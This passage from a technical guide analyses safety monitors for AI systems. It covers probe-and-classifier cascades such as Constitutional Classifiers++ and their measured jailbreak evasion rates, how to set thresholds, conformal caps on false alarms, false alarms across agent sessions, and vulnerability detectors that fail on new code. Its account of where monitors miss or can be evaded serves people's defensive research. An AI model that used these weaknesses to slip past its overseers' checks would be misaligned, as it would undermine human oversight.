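The two-threshold cascade of Kramár and colleagues lies between these arrangements, since the probe classifies clear cases and a language model the rest. If the probe directly flags a share a of harmful prompts and passes a share m to the language model, which flags a share d₂ of those, the detection rate is a + m × d₂. The same formula gives the false-alarm rate when the shares are measured on harmless prompts. A cascade that sent 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars overlap for most settings.

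### Constitutional Classifiers++

The most detailed account of a cascade on real traffic is *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which describes a later version of Anthropic's classifiers for guarding against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The paper compares four systems. The first, an older system, has separate classifiers for prompts and replies. The second replaces them with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the prompt. The third puts a smaller exchange classifier in front of a larger one. The fourth, the production system, uses a linear probe as the first check, which takes little compute. Anthropic's monitor for Claude Code also has two stages.

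To measure how well each system resisted deliberate evasion, the researchers paid people to look for ways past it. They then counted serious successes, which were attacks that got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| System | Computing cost | Production traffic refused | Serious successes / attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 / 695,000 |
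| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 2 / 226,000 |
| Two exchange classifiers | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 / 569,000 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 / 198,000 |

The compute savings are large and agree with the formula above. In the system with two exchange classifiers, the smaller one uses about a third as much compute as the larger and passes about 10% of traffic to it. The smaller classifier should account for 0.33 / (0.33 + 0.10), or 77%, of the total compute, which matches the share Cunningham and colleagues report. A probe takes almost no compute to run, so using one as the first check removes most of what remains. Better software and newer models also contributed to the savings.

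Cunningham and colleagues compare the production system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported for the original classifiers in 2025. But the Cunningham group's own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of requests, so most of that improvement came before the cascade. Compared with the system with two exchange classifiers, the production system cuts computation by a factor of eight but refuses 1.4 more requests in every 10,000. This comparison is inexact because the two systems protected different models. All these rates include correct refusals, so the false alarm rates can't be higher than these figures. The number of missed harmful requests is unknown.

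The evidence that the production system is harder to evade is weaker than it looks from the rates alone. It was evaded once in 198,000 attempts, a rate 3.7 times lower than the other system's 13 in 695,000. If the two systems were equally robust and attempts were independent, a result at least this favourable to the production system would still occur by chance about 15% of the time.

In the production system, the probe reads every exchange as the model writes its reply and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. These rates come from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, during which the system ran without blocking anything. Fewer than 1 in 100 of the exchanges sent on would have ended in a refusal. The final decision uses both scores:

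final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The scores here are logits, the values before they are converted to the range from 0 to 1, so either check can outweigh or confirm a weak signal from the other. Combining the two checks helps because they make different errors. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier evasion attempts, the probe's scores correlated less with the Haiku classifier's scores than the scores of two fine-tuned classifiers did with each other. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for this offline comparison using the same exchanges on which they measured the result, so the comparison probably overstates the gain somewhat.

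They train the probe on averages over 16 consecutive tokens, similar to the windows of Kramár and colleagues, so that one high-scoring token can't flag a whole reply. Training also gives the most weight to the highest-scoring tokens. A harmless opening to a reply that later becomes harmful therefore adds little to the training error, while a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless reply adds a lot. Without either change, the probe let through more attacks at the same refusal rate.

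The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the fine-tuned classifiers did. Cunningham and colleagues give no figure for this difference, which would hardly be visible in the overall refusal rate of 0.05%.

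## Setting the threshold

Once a monitor or cascade is ready, the operator has to choose the score above which it flags an item. The choice can be based on how bad each kind of error is, on how many flags reviewers can handle, or on a cap on false alarms. Weighing the errors against each other requires either a score that works as a probability or labelled examples of both harmful and harmless items. Matching the reviewers' capacity requires no labels, and capping false alarms requires only harmless examples.

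### What a miss and a false alarm cost

Suppose a script has a probability p of being harmful, a false alarm costs F, and a miss costs M. Flagging the script has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and letting it through has an expected cost of pM. Flagging is cheaper when (1 − p)F < pM, which rearranges to

p > F / (F + M)

If a false alarm costs $10 and a miss costs $990, the threshold is 0.01. The operator should still be willing to flag scripts that score exactly 0.01, even though 99% of them are harmless.

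This formula assigns zero cost to correct decisions. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a more general rule with a separate cost for each of the four outcomes. For example, if someone reviews every flag at a cost of R, and the review always prevents the harm, flagging costs R whether or not the script is harmful, and the threshold becomes R / M. Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different baselines. A well-known dataset of German loan applications assigns a cost of 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to refusing a bad one, although the bank has the same amount of money after either refusal.

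The rule requires p to be a real probability for current traffic, and a change in the base rate breaks this even if the monitor is otherwise perfect. Elkan shows how to correct for the change, provided harmful and harmless items each look the same as before. In terms of odds, p / (1 − p), the correction is

new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds)

A monitor trained on data that was half harmful might give a script a probability of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. In traffic that is 1% harmful, the odds are 9 × (1/99), so the probability is about 8%.

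Guard models' scores usually need more correction than this. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) examined nine guard models on 12 benchmarks and found them generally overconfident, with severe miscalibration on jailbreaks. A low average calibration error can hide poor scores on harmful inputs. Suppose a monitor gives a score of 0.01 to 9,000 harmless scripts and to 50 of the 100 harmful ones in the invented case. The true share of harmful scripts in this group is 0.55%, so the calibration error is less than half a percentage point. But the score is almost twice the true probability, and half of the harmful scripts received it. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) found that some detectors of planted instructions had a low calibration error overall but a very high one on the attacks alone.

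An operator with labelled examples can set the threshold without using probabilities, by comparing the total harm from misses and false alarms at each threshold. In the table of thresholds for the invented monitor in the first section, lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 catches 10 more harmful scripts and adds 396 false alarms. That is worthwhile if a miss is more than about 40 times as bad as a false alarm. Lowering it further to 0.3 catches 6 more scripts and adds 1,386 false alarms, which is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 231 times as bad. An operator who considers a miss 100 times as bad as a false alarm should therefore choose 0.5.

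If the base rate fell from 1% to 0.1%, lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 would catch only one more harmful script and raise about 400 more false alarms, so the same operator should choose 0.7. Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) point out that costs and base rates affect the best decision only through the ratio πM / ((1 − π)F), where π is the base rate. When harm becomes ten times rarer, a miss has to cost about ten times as much to justify the same threshold.

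Comparing the harm from misses with the harm from false alarms works best when the harm is familiar and can be measured in money, as with fraud or leaked access keys. It works badly for rare catastrophes, because a small change in the assumed harm from a miss moves the threshold a long way and nobody has enough examples to check the result.

### Precision when harm is rare

Let d be the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. Out of N items, πN are harmful and the monitor flags dπN of them. It also flags f(1 − π)N harmless ones. Dividing the correct flags by all flags gives

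precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Anthropic measured a 17% miss rate and a 0.4% false-alarm rate for its Claude Code monitor ("Monitors that approve or block a coding agent's actions" covers the measurements). Suppose a monitor with these rates screens one million items a day, of which 100 are harmful. It catches 83 of them and flags about 4,000 of the 999,900 harmless items, so about 2% of its roughly 4,080 flags are correct.

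Better detection would hardly raise precision, since a monitor that caught all 100 would still reach only 2.4%. To make half of the flags correct while still catching 83, the operator would need a false-alarm rate of 0.0083%, or about 1 in 12,000. The table shows precision for other combinations, with the detection rate fixed at 83%.

| Harmful items | False-alarm rate 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
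| 1 in 10,000 | 2% | 8% | 45% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 17% | 45% | 89% |
| 1 in 100 | 68% | 89% | 99% |

This argument is old in computer security. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) imagined a small computer installation that produces a million log records a day. If there are two intrusions a day and each leaves ten records, the base rate is 2 in 100,000. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, only about 2% of alarms would be real, even if the detector caught every intrusion. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, about two thirds would be real, or 58% if the detection rate were a more realistic 70%. Axelsson concluded that false alarms, not misses, limit how useful an intrusion detector can be.

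Axelsson acknowledged that his numbers were assumptions, and the conclusion also depends on what happens after an alarm. He considered a single security officer with other duties, who would soon learn to ignore alarms that were nearly always false, even if there were few enough to investigate. A precision of 2% matters much less when a flag leads only to a second check or a retry.

### What reviewers can handle

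If each of the 4,080 flags takes three minutes to review, the work takes 204 hours a day and requires about 26 full-time reviewers. That is roughly two and a half hours for each harmful item found. This is well worth the time if the harm is serious enough, but most companies will have fewer than 26 reviewers.

Suppose the company has five reviewers who can each read 160 flags a day, or 800 in total. The operator takes a recent sample of traffic and sets the threshold at the score that 0.08% of items exceed. This needs no labels, and it limits the false-alarm rate to about 0.08% as long as the scores don't shift. Precision still can't exceed 12.5%, because there are only 100 harmful items. The detection rate will be below 83%. How far below depends on how well the monitor ranks harmful items above harmless ones, which the operator can't measure without harmful examples.

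The company could instead rank each day's items and review the top 800. The workload would then never vary, but the monitor couldn't block anything until the day's ranking was complete. The effective threshold would also rise whenever scores rose. If 2,000 harmful items arrived on one day, reviewers would still see only 800 flags, and their queue would be the same length as on any other day. With a fixed threshold the queue would grow, which is inconvenient but would show reviewers that something had changed.

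Setting the threshold by reviewer capacity suits reviews done after the fact. It is a poor way to decide what to block automatically, because the number of reviewers doesn't determine how many users the monitor can reasonably interrupt.

### False alarms over a session

For a coding agent, the user's experience depends on the whole session. False alarms add up over its actions as they do over the tokens of a reply. With m checked actions and independent errors, the chance of at least one is

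1 − (1 − f)ᵐ

With a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per action, a session of 200 checked actions has a 55% chance of at least one false alarm. The chance is 18% for 50 actions and 98% for 1,000. To keep the chance at 5% over 200 actions, the operator would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.026% per action.

False alarms in real sessions probably cluster, since an agent doing unusual but legitimate work will take many similar actions. If they came in groups of four, the average would still be 0.8 false alarms per 200 actions, but only about 18% of sessions would have any.

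Bunching of false alarms affects rules that stop an agent after repeated denials, such as Anthropic's limit of three in a row. If false alarms were independent and occurred on 0.4% of actions, about one in 79,000 harmless sessions of 200 actions would hit the limit. If the overall rate were the same but the agent's next attempt after each false alarm had a 50% chance of another, about one in ten would. A developer therefore can't predict from the rate per action how often such a rule will stop legitimate work, and should measure this on complete sessions.

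### Setting a cap with conformal calibration

A cap on false alarms makes sense when each one interrupts a user and no reviewer checks it first. It also helps when the known harmful examples are too few or too old to represent those the monitor will receive. The operator decides what share of harmless items the monitor may flag, then finds the lowest threshold that keeps the monitor within that limit.

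Choosing the threshold that flags exactly the permitted share of a sample of harmless items gives a true false-alarm rate above that share about half the time, because a random sample is about as likely to make the threshold too low as too high. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated this method 1,000 times with a cap of 5%, and the true rate exceeded the cap in about half of the simulations.

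Conformal calibration makes a small correction that allows a precise guarantee. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe a version that uses only clean data. For a monitor, the steps are:

1. Freeze the monitor, including any prompt it uses.
2. Collect n harmless items that played no part in training it.
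3. Score them and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
4. Compute k = (n + 1)(1 − a), rounded up to a whole number.
5. Use the kth score as the threshold and flag anything above it.

With 1,999 harmless scripts and a cap of 1%, k is 2,000 × 0.99 = 1,980, so the threshold is the 1,980th lowest score, and 19 scores lie above it.

This works because, if a new harmless script is of the same kind as the other 1,999, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 2,000 among all the scores. The monitor flags the script only if its score is one of the 20 highest, so the probability of a false alarm is 20 in 2,000, or 1%. This is true regardless of how the scores are distributed or how good the monitor is. Tied scores can only lower the false-alarm rate.

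A stricter cap needs a larger sample. If k is greater than n, there is no kth score to use, so n must be at least 1/a − 1. A cap of 1% needs at least 99 harmless examples, and a cap of 0.1% needs at least 999. With exactly 999, the threshold is the highest score in the sample, so a single unusual script determines it.

### What the guarantee covers

The 1% in the example is an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. The operator has only one set, and the threshold computed from it may be too low. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) shows that an operator with an "unlucky" set can keep exceeding the cap as long as the threshold is in use.

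Tong and colleagues offer a stricter rule for operators who want confidence in their particular threshold. The operator raises k until the chance that the true false-alarm rate exceeds the cap is at most a chosen value, such as 5%. The table compares the two rules for a cap of 0.1%.

| Harmless examples | Rule | Scores above the threshold | Average false-alarm rate | Chance that the true rate exceeds 0.1% |
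|---|---|---|---|---|
| 999 | Conformal | 0 | 0.1% | 37% |
| 2,995 | Tong and colleagues | 0 | 0.03% | 5% |
| 9,999 | Conformal | 9 | 0.1% | 46% |
| 9,999 | Tong and colleagues | 4 | 0.05% | 3% |

With the ordinary conformal threshold, a larger sample reduces how far the true false-alarm rate is likely to exceed the cap, but not the chance that it does. For a cap of 0.1%, there is a 5% chance that the true rate is above 0.3% with 999 examples, and a 5% chance that it is above 0.16% with 9,999. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest that 1,000 examples are enough for most purposes, but their illustration uses a cap of 10%, where the true rate usually falls between 8% and 12%. With a cap of 0.1%, 1,000 examples are barely enough to set a threshold at all.

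The stricter rule reduces detection somewhat and applies to one cap chosen in advance. Bates and colleagues derive a limit that holds for all thresholds at once, which suits an operator who wants to compare several before choosing one.

These guarantees do not limit misses. If a monitor's scores were random numbers, conformal calibration would still hold false alarms at 1%, and the monitor would detect 1% of harmful items. The guarantee also applies only to the overall false alarm rate across harmless items, so a security team that makes up 1% of the traffic could have all of its scripts flagged without breaking a 1% cap. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend calibrating each group separately when this matters. Each group then needs its own sample, so a 0.1% cap for each of eight teams would take at least 999 harmless scripts per team, or 7,992 in total.

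The same approach works for sessions. The operator records the highest score in each of n harmless sessions and calibrates the threshold on those scores. This caps the share of harmless sessions with any false alarm, however much errors cluster within a session. A cap of 5% needs at least 19 sessions.

Harmful items mistakenly included in the "harmless" calibration data raise the threshold. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) proves that this tends to make the method too cautious about flagging. False alarms stay within the cap, but the monitor misses more harmful items. The effect is worst for the strictest caps. With 999 calibration examples and a cap of 0.1%, if one example is a harmful script with a very high score, that score becomes the threshold, and the monitor flags only scripts that score higher.

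The most important assumption for a deployed monitor is exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration items and future harmless items is equally likely. This holds if the items are independent draws from the same source, but fails if the engineers take up a new language or the assistant starts writing longer scripts. Weighted conformal methods, covered in "Detecting drift in use and recalibrating", can correct for some of these changes.

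### An email classifier with a new source of mail

In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) tested conformal calibration on classifiers that detect phishing and spam emails. The task differs from monitoring a model's outputs, but they also directly tested what happens when harmless items come from a new source. They scored emails with BERT, a small language model they fine-tuned for the task, and by asking Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o for a probability. They calibrated on 2,000 legitimate emails with a 1% cap on false alarms, and compared the result with an ordinary threshold chosen on separate validation data.

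| Classifier | False alarms, ordinary threshold | False alarms, conformal | Detection, ordinary threshold | Detection, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.8% | 0.6% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.0% | 0.8% | 93.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 0.1% | 88.7% | 56.4% |

Conformal calibration kept all three classifiers within the cap, but it made GPT-4o nearly useless. GPT-4o gave only ten different scores across all the emails, so moving the threshold by one step changed the result for a large block of emails, and no step gave a false-alarm rate close to 1%. Averaging three randomized answers per email produced 105 different scores and a detection rate of 73.2%, with a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. An operator using a prompted model with a strict cap should first check how many different scores it gives.

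The advantage over ordinary thresholds is less certain than it appears from the table. If the 1,705 legitimate emails in the validation data were a random sample of the same mail as the test emails, a threshold that flagged at most 1% of them should have flagged at most about 1.6% of the test emails, not 4.0%. Claude's result is more likely due to some difference between the two sets, or to how the software handled tied scores, than to the lack of a formal guarantee.

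Bista and colleagues then calibrated on legitimate mail from one collection and tested on another, with the cap still at 1%. One collection came from Enron, an American energy company, and had only the text of each message. The other came from SpamAssassin, a spam-filter project, and included full headers.

| Classifier | Legitimate test mail | False alarms, calibrated on same source | False alarms, calibrated on other source |
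|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | SpamAssassin (801 emails) | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | SpamAssassin | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| GPT-4o | SpamAssassin | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Enron (3,110 emails) | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o | Enron | 0.1% | 1.7% |

BERT's rate of 2.1%, more than twice the cap, comes from about 17 false alarms among 801 emails. The 95% interval runs from 1.2% to 3.4%, so chance is unlikely to explain the excess. GPT-4o's rate on the Enron mail changed even more, from 0.1% to 1.7%. Claude's rates didn't change, probably because it produced only 11 different scores, which left so few possible thresholds that both collections led to the same one.

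These violations are fairly small given how different the two collections are, but no theorem guaranteed that they would be. Bista and colleagues state that under shift the false-alarm rate can be as high as a + ε, where ε is the total variation distance, the largest difference in any event's probability between the old and new harmless mail. If a new source supplied 5% of the harmless mail, ε could be as much as 0.05, and a cap of 1% would guarantee only that the false-alarm rate stays at or below 6%. A simple word-based classifier could tell the study's sources of mail apart with 97.7% accuracy, so ε is probably close to 1 for a complete change of source. The limit would then allow almost any false-alarm rate.

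A cap on the false alarm rate can hold and still allow too many false alarms to be practical. Bista and colleagues propose a system that applies several caps to the same score, with harsher responses at higher scores. It clears an email automatically only if fewer than about 90% of legitimate calibration emails score below it. The guarantee therefore permits up to 10% of legitimate mail to go to an analyst or receive a harsher response. In their example of a company with 50,000 emails a day, 1% of them phishing, that would allow almost 5,000 false alarms a day.

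### How many harmless examples a claim needs

The rule of three, given in the section on testing, sets an upper limit of 3/n on the false alarm rate when a test of n trials produces no false alarms. A vendor's report of no false alarms in 3,000 trials is therefore compatible with a rate of 0.1%. At that rate, traffic of one million items a day would produce about 1,000 false alarms daily.

Each false alarm in the test raises the number of harmless items required. Showing with 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is below 0.1% requires about 4,700 harmless items with one false alarm, 6,300 with two, and 10,500 with five.

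A good monitor would also often fail a test with the minimum of 3,000 harmless items. A monitor with a true false-alarm rate of 0.05%, half the claimed limit, would produce no false alarms on 3,000 items only 22% of the time. With 10,500 items and up to five false alarms allowed, it would pass 57% of the time. A developer who wants to prove a rate of at most 0.1% needs well over 10,000 harmless items or a monitor that is much better than the claim.

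## Monitors that read code for vulnerabilities and malicious behaviour

A monitor that reads code may look for vulnerabilities, which are mistakes an attacker could exploit, or for malicious code, which is written to do harm. Guard models trained on conversations are a poor starting point, since the one Feng and colleagues trained flagged none of the insecure programs in MOOD. Researchers have instead trained detectors on large collections of code, but many that scored well at first did much worse on code from other projects or later years.

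### What a single function doesn't reveal

Suppose a C loop copies items into a buffer that holds n of them, with the index i starting at 0. The loop is safe if it runs while `i < n`, but with `i <= n` it writes one item past the end of the buffer, which an attacker may be able to exploit. The two versions differ by one character, so a monitor that scores code by general resemblance gives them nearly the same score, and almost any threshold flags both or neither.

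A function's own code often doesn't show whether it is vulnerable. A function that copies text without checking its length is safe if all the code that calls it has already checked. Yet most research detectors see one function at a time. *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (Li, Bui and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which 88% of studies set the task up this way. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024) examined 100 supposedly vulnerable functions from each of three datasets. It found 39 real vulnerabilities in the BigVul sample and 65 in the DiverseVul sample, and the reviewers could not have recognized any of these 104 from the function's own code. *VulnLLM-R* (2025) reports that missing context also causes false alarms in a model trained to reason about vulnerabilities.

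### Labels taken from past fixes

Programmers save each set of changes to a program as a commit. To build a large dataset with little effort, researchers collect commits that fixed known vulnerabilities and label the old version of every changed function as vulnerable. They label the new versions and any unchanged functions as harmless.

A dataset that marks every function changed in a commit as vulnerable will mislabel some when the commit changes more than the faulty function. *VulValidate* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) describes a commit to Zstandard, Facebook's compression library, that changed four functions. One lacked a buffer size check. The commit only added debugging messages to the other three, but BigVul labels all four as vulnerable.

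Estimates of how common such errors are vary widely. Three audits of the Devign dataset found that 24%, 47% and 80% of the "vulnerable" labels were correct. The samples were small, and the audits also defined "vulnerable" differently. According to *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, the audit with the highest figure could accept a function as vulnerable merely because it called a vulnerable one.

Zhang and Chen checked vulnerability labels by running the code instead of reading it. They gave a Claude Opus 5 agent all 35,849 functions labelled vulnerable in BigVul, DiverseVul and PrimeVul. For each function, the agent tried to build the program from before and after the fix, find an input that triggered the defect, and run that input on both versions. It confirmed 57.2% of the labels and rejected 19.0%. It could not decide on 22.3% and got no usable result for 1.5%. If its decisions are right,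 between 57% and 81% of the labels are correct.

Those decisions look reasonably good. Zhang and Chen reviewed 581 of them without knowing what the agent had decided, and their reviews supported 545. The agent also agreed with the labels from *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* on 71 of 92 BigVul functions, about the rate at which two human audits agreed with each other. In most disagreements, the agent confirmed a defect in a function that the human reviewers considered secure. Some of these cases depend on whether to count a defect other than the one the commit was meant to fix.

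Wrong labels distort the measured detection rate. If a share w of the functions labelled vulnerable are in fact harmless, and the detector treats them like any other harmless function, then

measured detection rate = (1 − w) × true detection rate + w × false-alarm rate

If 25% of the functions labelled vulnerable are not actually vulnerable, a detector that catches 90% of real vulnerabilities and has a false-alarm rate of 1% would appear to catch only 68%. Wrong labels can also make a detector look better than it is. A detector trained on the same kind of labels may learn to flag whatever programmers tend to change during a security fix, which raises its test score. When Zhang and Chen corrected the test labels and kept five detectors' scores fixed, F1 on BigVul fell for all five, by between 0.04 and 0.27. Some of that drop occurred because fewer functions counted as vulnerable after the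 correction, which lowers F1 by itself. Retraining on corrected labels raised F1 again for four of the five.

Duplicates cause a different problem, because a detector can get a test function right by memorizing it if it was also in the training set. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, found that 12.7% of the vulnerable functions in BigVul's test set also appeared in its training set. In CVEfixes, another popular dataset, 18.9% did. But exact copies can't explain the largest drops in performance. If a detector caught half of the vulnerable functions in CVEfixes that weren't copies, catching every copy would raise its measured detection rate only from 50% to 59%.

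Near-duplicates are harder to count. Programmers often fix the same mistake in several functions at once, and a random split puts some of those functions in the training set and others in the test set. Datasets also overlap. Li and colleagues found 69.8% of PrimeVul's vulnerabilities in DiverseVul, so training on one and testing on the other is not an independent test. Zhang and Chen audited three datasets and found that 10.5% of the functions labelled vulnerable also appear with a harmless label, usually in a different dataset.

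### From early detectors to PrimeVul

*Deep Learning based Vulnerability Detection* (Chakraborty, Krishna and colleagues, 2020) tested detectors with good published results on code from real projects. F1 fell by about 73% on average, and was still about 54% below the published results after retraining on the real code. Two detectors with a published F1 of 85% reached roughly 15% on one of the new datasets, even with retraining.

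F1 exaggerates the failure if vulnerable functions are rarer in the new data. A detector with a detection rate of 85% and a false-alarm rate of 15% has an F1 of 85% when half the functions are vulnerable and 53% when a tenth are. That effect is too small to explain a fall from 85% to 15%. *Revisiting the Performance of Deep Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection on Realistic Datasets* (2024) found a similar collapse with four detectors on the complete source code of ten projects. Precision fell by up to 95 percentage points, and false alarms were common.

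Ding and colleagues built PrimeVul to make such tests more trustworthy. They merged four earlier datasets and removed copies, including those that differed only in spacing. They labelled a function as vulnerable only if the fix changed no other function, or if the public description of the vulnerability pointed to it. In two samples of 50, 86% and 92% of the labels were correct. They sorted the functions by date, used the oldest 80% for training and the newest 10% for testing, and kept functions from the same commit in the same split.

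They also proposed measuring the miss rate with the threshold set to keep the false-alarm rate at or below 0.5%, which suits an operator better than F1 does. The table gives this miss rate for five language models fine-tuned as detectors.

| Model | Trained and tested on BigVul | Trained on BigVul, tested on PrimeVul | Trained and tested on PrimeVul |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5 | 77.3% | 96.0% | 89.9% |
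| CodeBERT | 81.8% | 95.5% | 88.8% |
| UniXcoder | 62.3% | 95.1% | 89.2% |
| StarCoder2 | 69.1% | 96.8% | 89.6% |
| CodeGen2.5 | 61.7% | 95.7% | 91.5% |

Flagging at random would miss 99.5% of vulnerabilities, so the detectors trained on BigVul were only slightly better than chance on PrimeVul. They failed to rank vulnerable code above safe code, because the measure already allows each detector a suitable threshold. The paper's best-known result, that StarCoder2's F1 fell from 68% to 3%, compares the first column with the second. When StarCoder2 was trained on PrimeVul, its F1 was 18%.

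Even the best result in the last column would be hard to use. On PrimeVul's test set of 695 vulnerable and 25,216 harmless functions, CodeBERT would catch 78 of the vulnerable ones and raise up to 126 false alarms, a precision of about 38%. If only one function in 1,000 were vulnerable, precision would be about 2% with the same detection and false-alarm rates.

### Newer models on PrimeVul

*LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics* (2025) reports that the best F1 for fine-tuned detectors on PrimeVul was still only around 20%. A simple classifier that used only code metrics, such as a function's size and complexity, did about as well as the language models. The language models may therefore have learned little more than that long, complicated functions are riskier.

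Prompted general-purpose models catch many more vulnerabilities but also raise far more false alarms. In *TREAT* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest on single PrimeVul functions, with 69.5% accuracy and an F1 of 73.7%. If half the functions were vulnerable, these scores correspond to a detection rate of about 85% and a false-alarm rate of about 46%. Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged both the vulnerable and the fixed version in 72.4% of pairs, so it wrongly flagged at least that share of the fixed functions.

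In *Structured Security Explanations for Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Pro had a false-alarm rate of 28.5% on 526 PrimeVul functions. The paper's own system, a classifier trained on code and explanations written by language models, had a rate of 31.5%. Semgrep, a conventional rule-based pattern matcher, raised no false alarms but detected only 0.4% of the vulnerabilities. At DeepSeek's rate, the harmless functions in PrimeVul's full test set would produce about 7,200 false alarms, while a 0.5% cap allows 126. On another dataset, *VulAgent* (2025) found false-alarm rates above 90% for some systems built on language models.

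These results are for models that judge a function by reading it. An agent that can run the program has much better evidence, as Zhang and Chen's audit demonstrates. But their agent was given the fix, which showed it where to look, and a monitor of new code would have no fix to consult. Running experiments on every function would also be expensive, so an operator would probably use such an agent only as the second check in a cascade.

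### New projects and later dates

Date-ordered testing was already established in malware research. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) asked why classifiers of malicious Android apps had reported F1 scores of up to 0.99 when the problem was not solved. They found that researchers commonly trained classifiers on newer apps and tested them on older ones, although a deployed classifier cannot be trained on apps that don't exist yet. Researchers also commonly used test sets with an unrealistic share of malware. If the malicious apps in a dataset are newer than the harmless ones, a classifier can score well by estimating an app's age.

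Pendlebury and colleagues set rules that prevent both mistakes, and applied them to three classifiers using 129,000 apps spanning over three years. Their method measures performance in successive periods after training, so an operator can see how quickly a classifier gets worse. An extended version, *TESSERACT* (2024), found that classifiers may not perform consistently over time even with retraining.

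PrimeVul's test set is newer than its training set, but PrimeVul also differs from BigVul in its labels, duplicates and base rate, so we can't tell from the drop between the two datasets how much the dates matter. Ievtushenko, Lämmel and Jürjens (2026) separated some of these factors in *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances*. They collected 8,065 pairs of C and C++ functions, each a vulnerable version and its fix, and fine-tuned CodeBERT to tell the versions apart. Part of the test set came from projects absent from the training data, and another part from vulnerabilities disclosed in 2024, later than those in training. The rates below follow from the counts and percentages they report.

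| Test pairs | Vulnerable versions missed | Fixed versions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| New projects (148) | 46% | 51% |
| Later dates (121) | 45% | 40% |
| All others (576) | 30% | 40% |

New projects raised both the false-alarm rate and the miss rate, while later dates raised only the miss rate. An operator who watched only false alarms would therefore not have noticed the effect of time. Ievtushenko and colleagues conclude that new projects reduce accuracy the most, but with so few pairs, the difference in accuracy (51.7% for new projects, 57.4% for later dates) could be due to chance.

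These false-alarm rates don't apply to ordinary code, because every harmless function in the test is a repaired version of a vulnerable one. The test is too easy in one respect, because the researchers used the location of the fix to shorten long functions to the changed lines and the code around them, which is information that a monitor wouldn't have.

The detector judged both versions correctly in only 19% of pairs from new projects and 20% of pairs from later dates. Ievtushenko and colleagues compare this with the 25% expected from guessing and conclude that the detector systematically misjudges fixes. But the 25% figure assumes that the two versions are labelled independently, and the detector usually gave them the same label. When it gave them different labels, it was right in 24 of 30 pairs from later dates, much better than chance, and in 28 of 51 pairs from new projects, about chance.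 Ding and colleagues similarly report that GPT-4 did no better than guessing on PrimeVul's pairs. When GPT-4 reasoned step by step and gave the two versions different labels, it was right in 73 of 120 pairs, slightly better than chance.

Ievtushenko and colleagues also tested an anomaly detector, which measures how far a function's activations lie from those of the nearest training example. The vulnerability detector's accuracy was 83% on the tenth of functions closest to the training data and 48% on the tenth farthest away. Distance only weakly predicted which individual answers were wrong, with an AUROC of 0.593. Even among the closest 30% of functions, the vulnerability detector flagged about a third of those that had been fixed. The confidence of a larger model, Qwen2.5-Coder, was a worse indicator of errors. Its accuracy fell from 68% to 54% as distance increased, while its average confidence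 fell only from about 81% to 78%.

### Better labels and fewer false alarms

The choice of training data affects false alarms more than an ordinary test suggests. Li and colleagues trained the same small model, UniXcoder, on different datasets and tested each version on BenchVul, a manually checked benchmark with equal numbers of vulnerable and fixed functions. The false-alarm rates below are calculated from the accuracy and detection rates they report for 230 pairs of C and C++ functions.

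| Training data | Accuracy on the same dataset | Detection rate on BenchVul | False-alarm rate on BenchVul |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 77.6% | 98.7% | 88% |
| CVEfixes | 71.3% | 63.5% | 39% |
| DiverseVul | 58.8% | 81.1% | 42% |
| PrimeVul | 54.9% | 81.6% | 40% |
| TitanVul | 58.4% | 55.7% | 10% |

The version trained on BigVul had the best result on its own dataset but flagged nearly everything in BenchVul. The researchers built their own dataset, TitanVul, by merging seven public collections and using language models to remove changes that weren't real security fixes. Quality seems to have mattered more than quantity, since a version trained on all the public datasets together was right on 64.7% of the full benchmark, compared with 76.7% for the version trained on TitanVul. But TitanVul and BenchVul come from the same seven collections, and language models helped to filter both. Although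 the researchers removed functions that appeared in both, results are likely to be worse on an unrelated source.

### Code written by models

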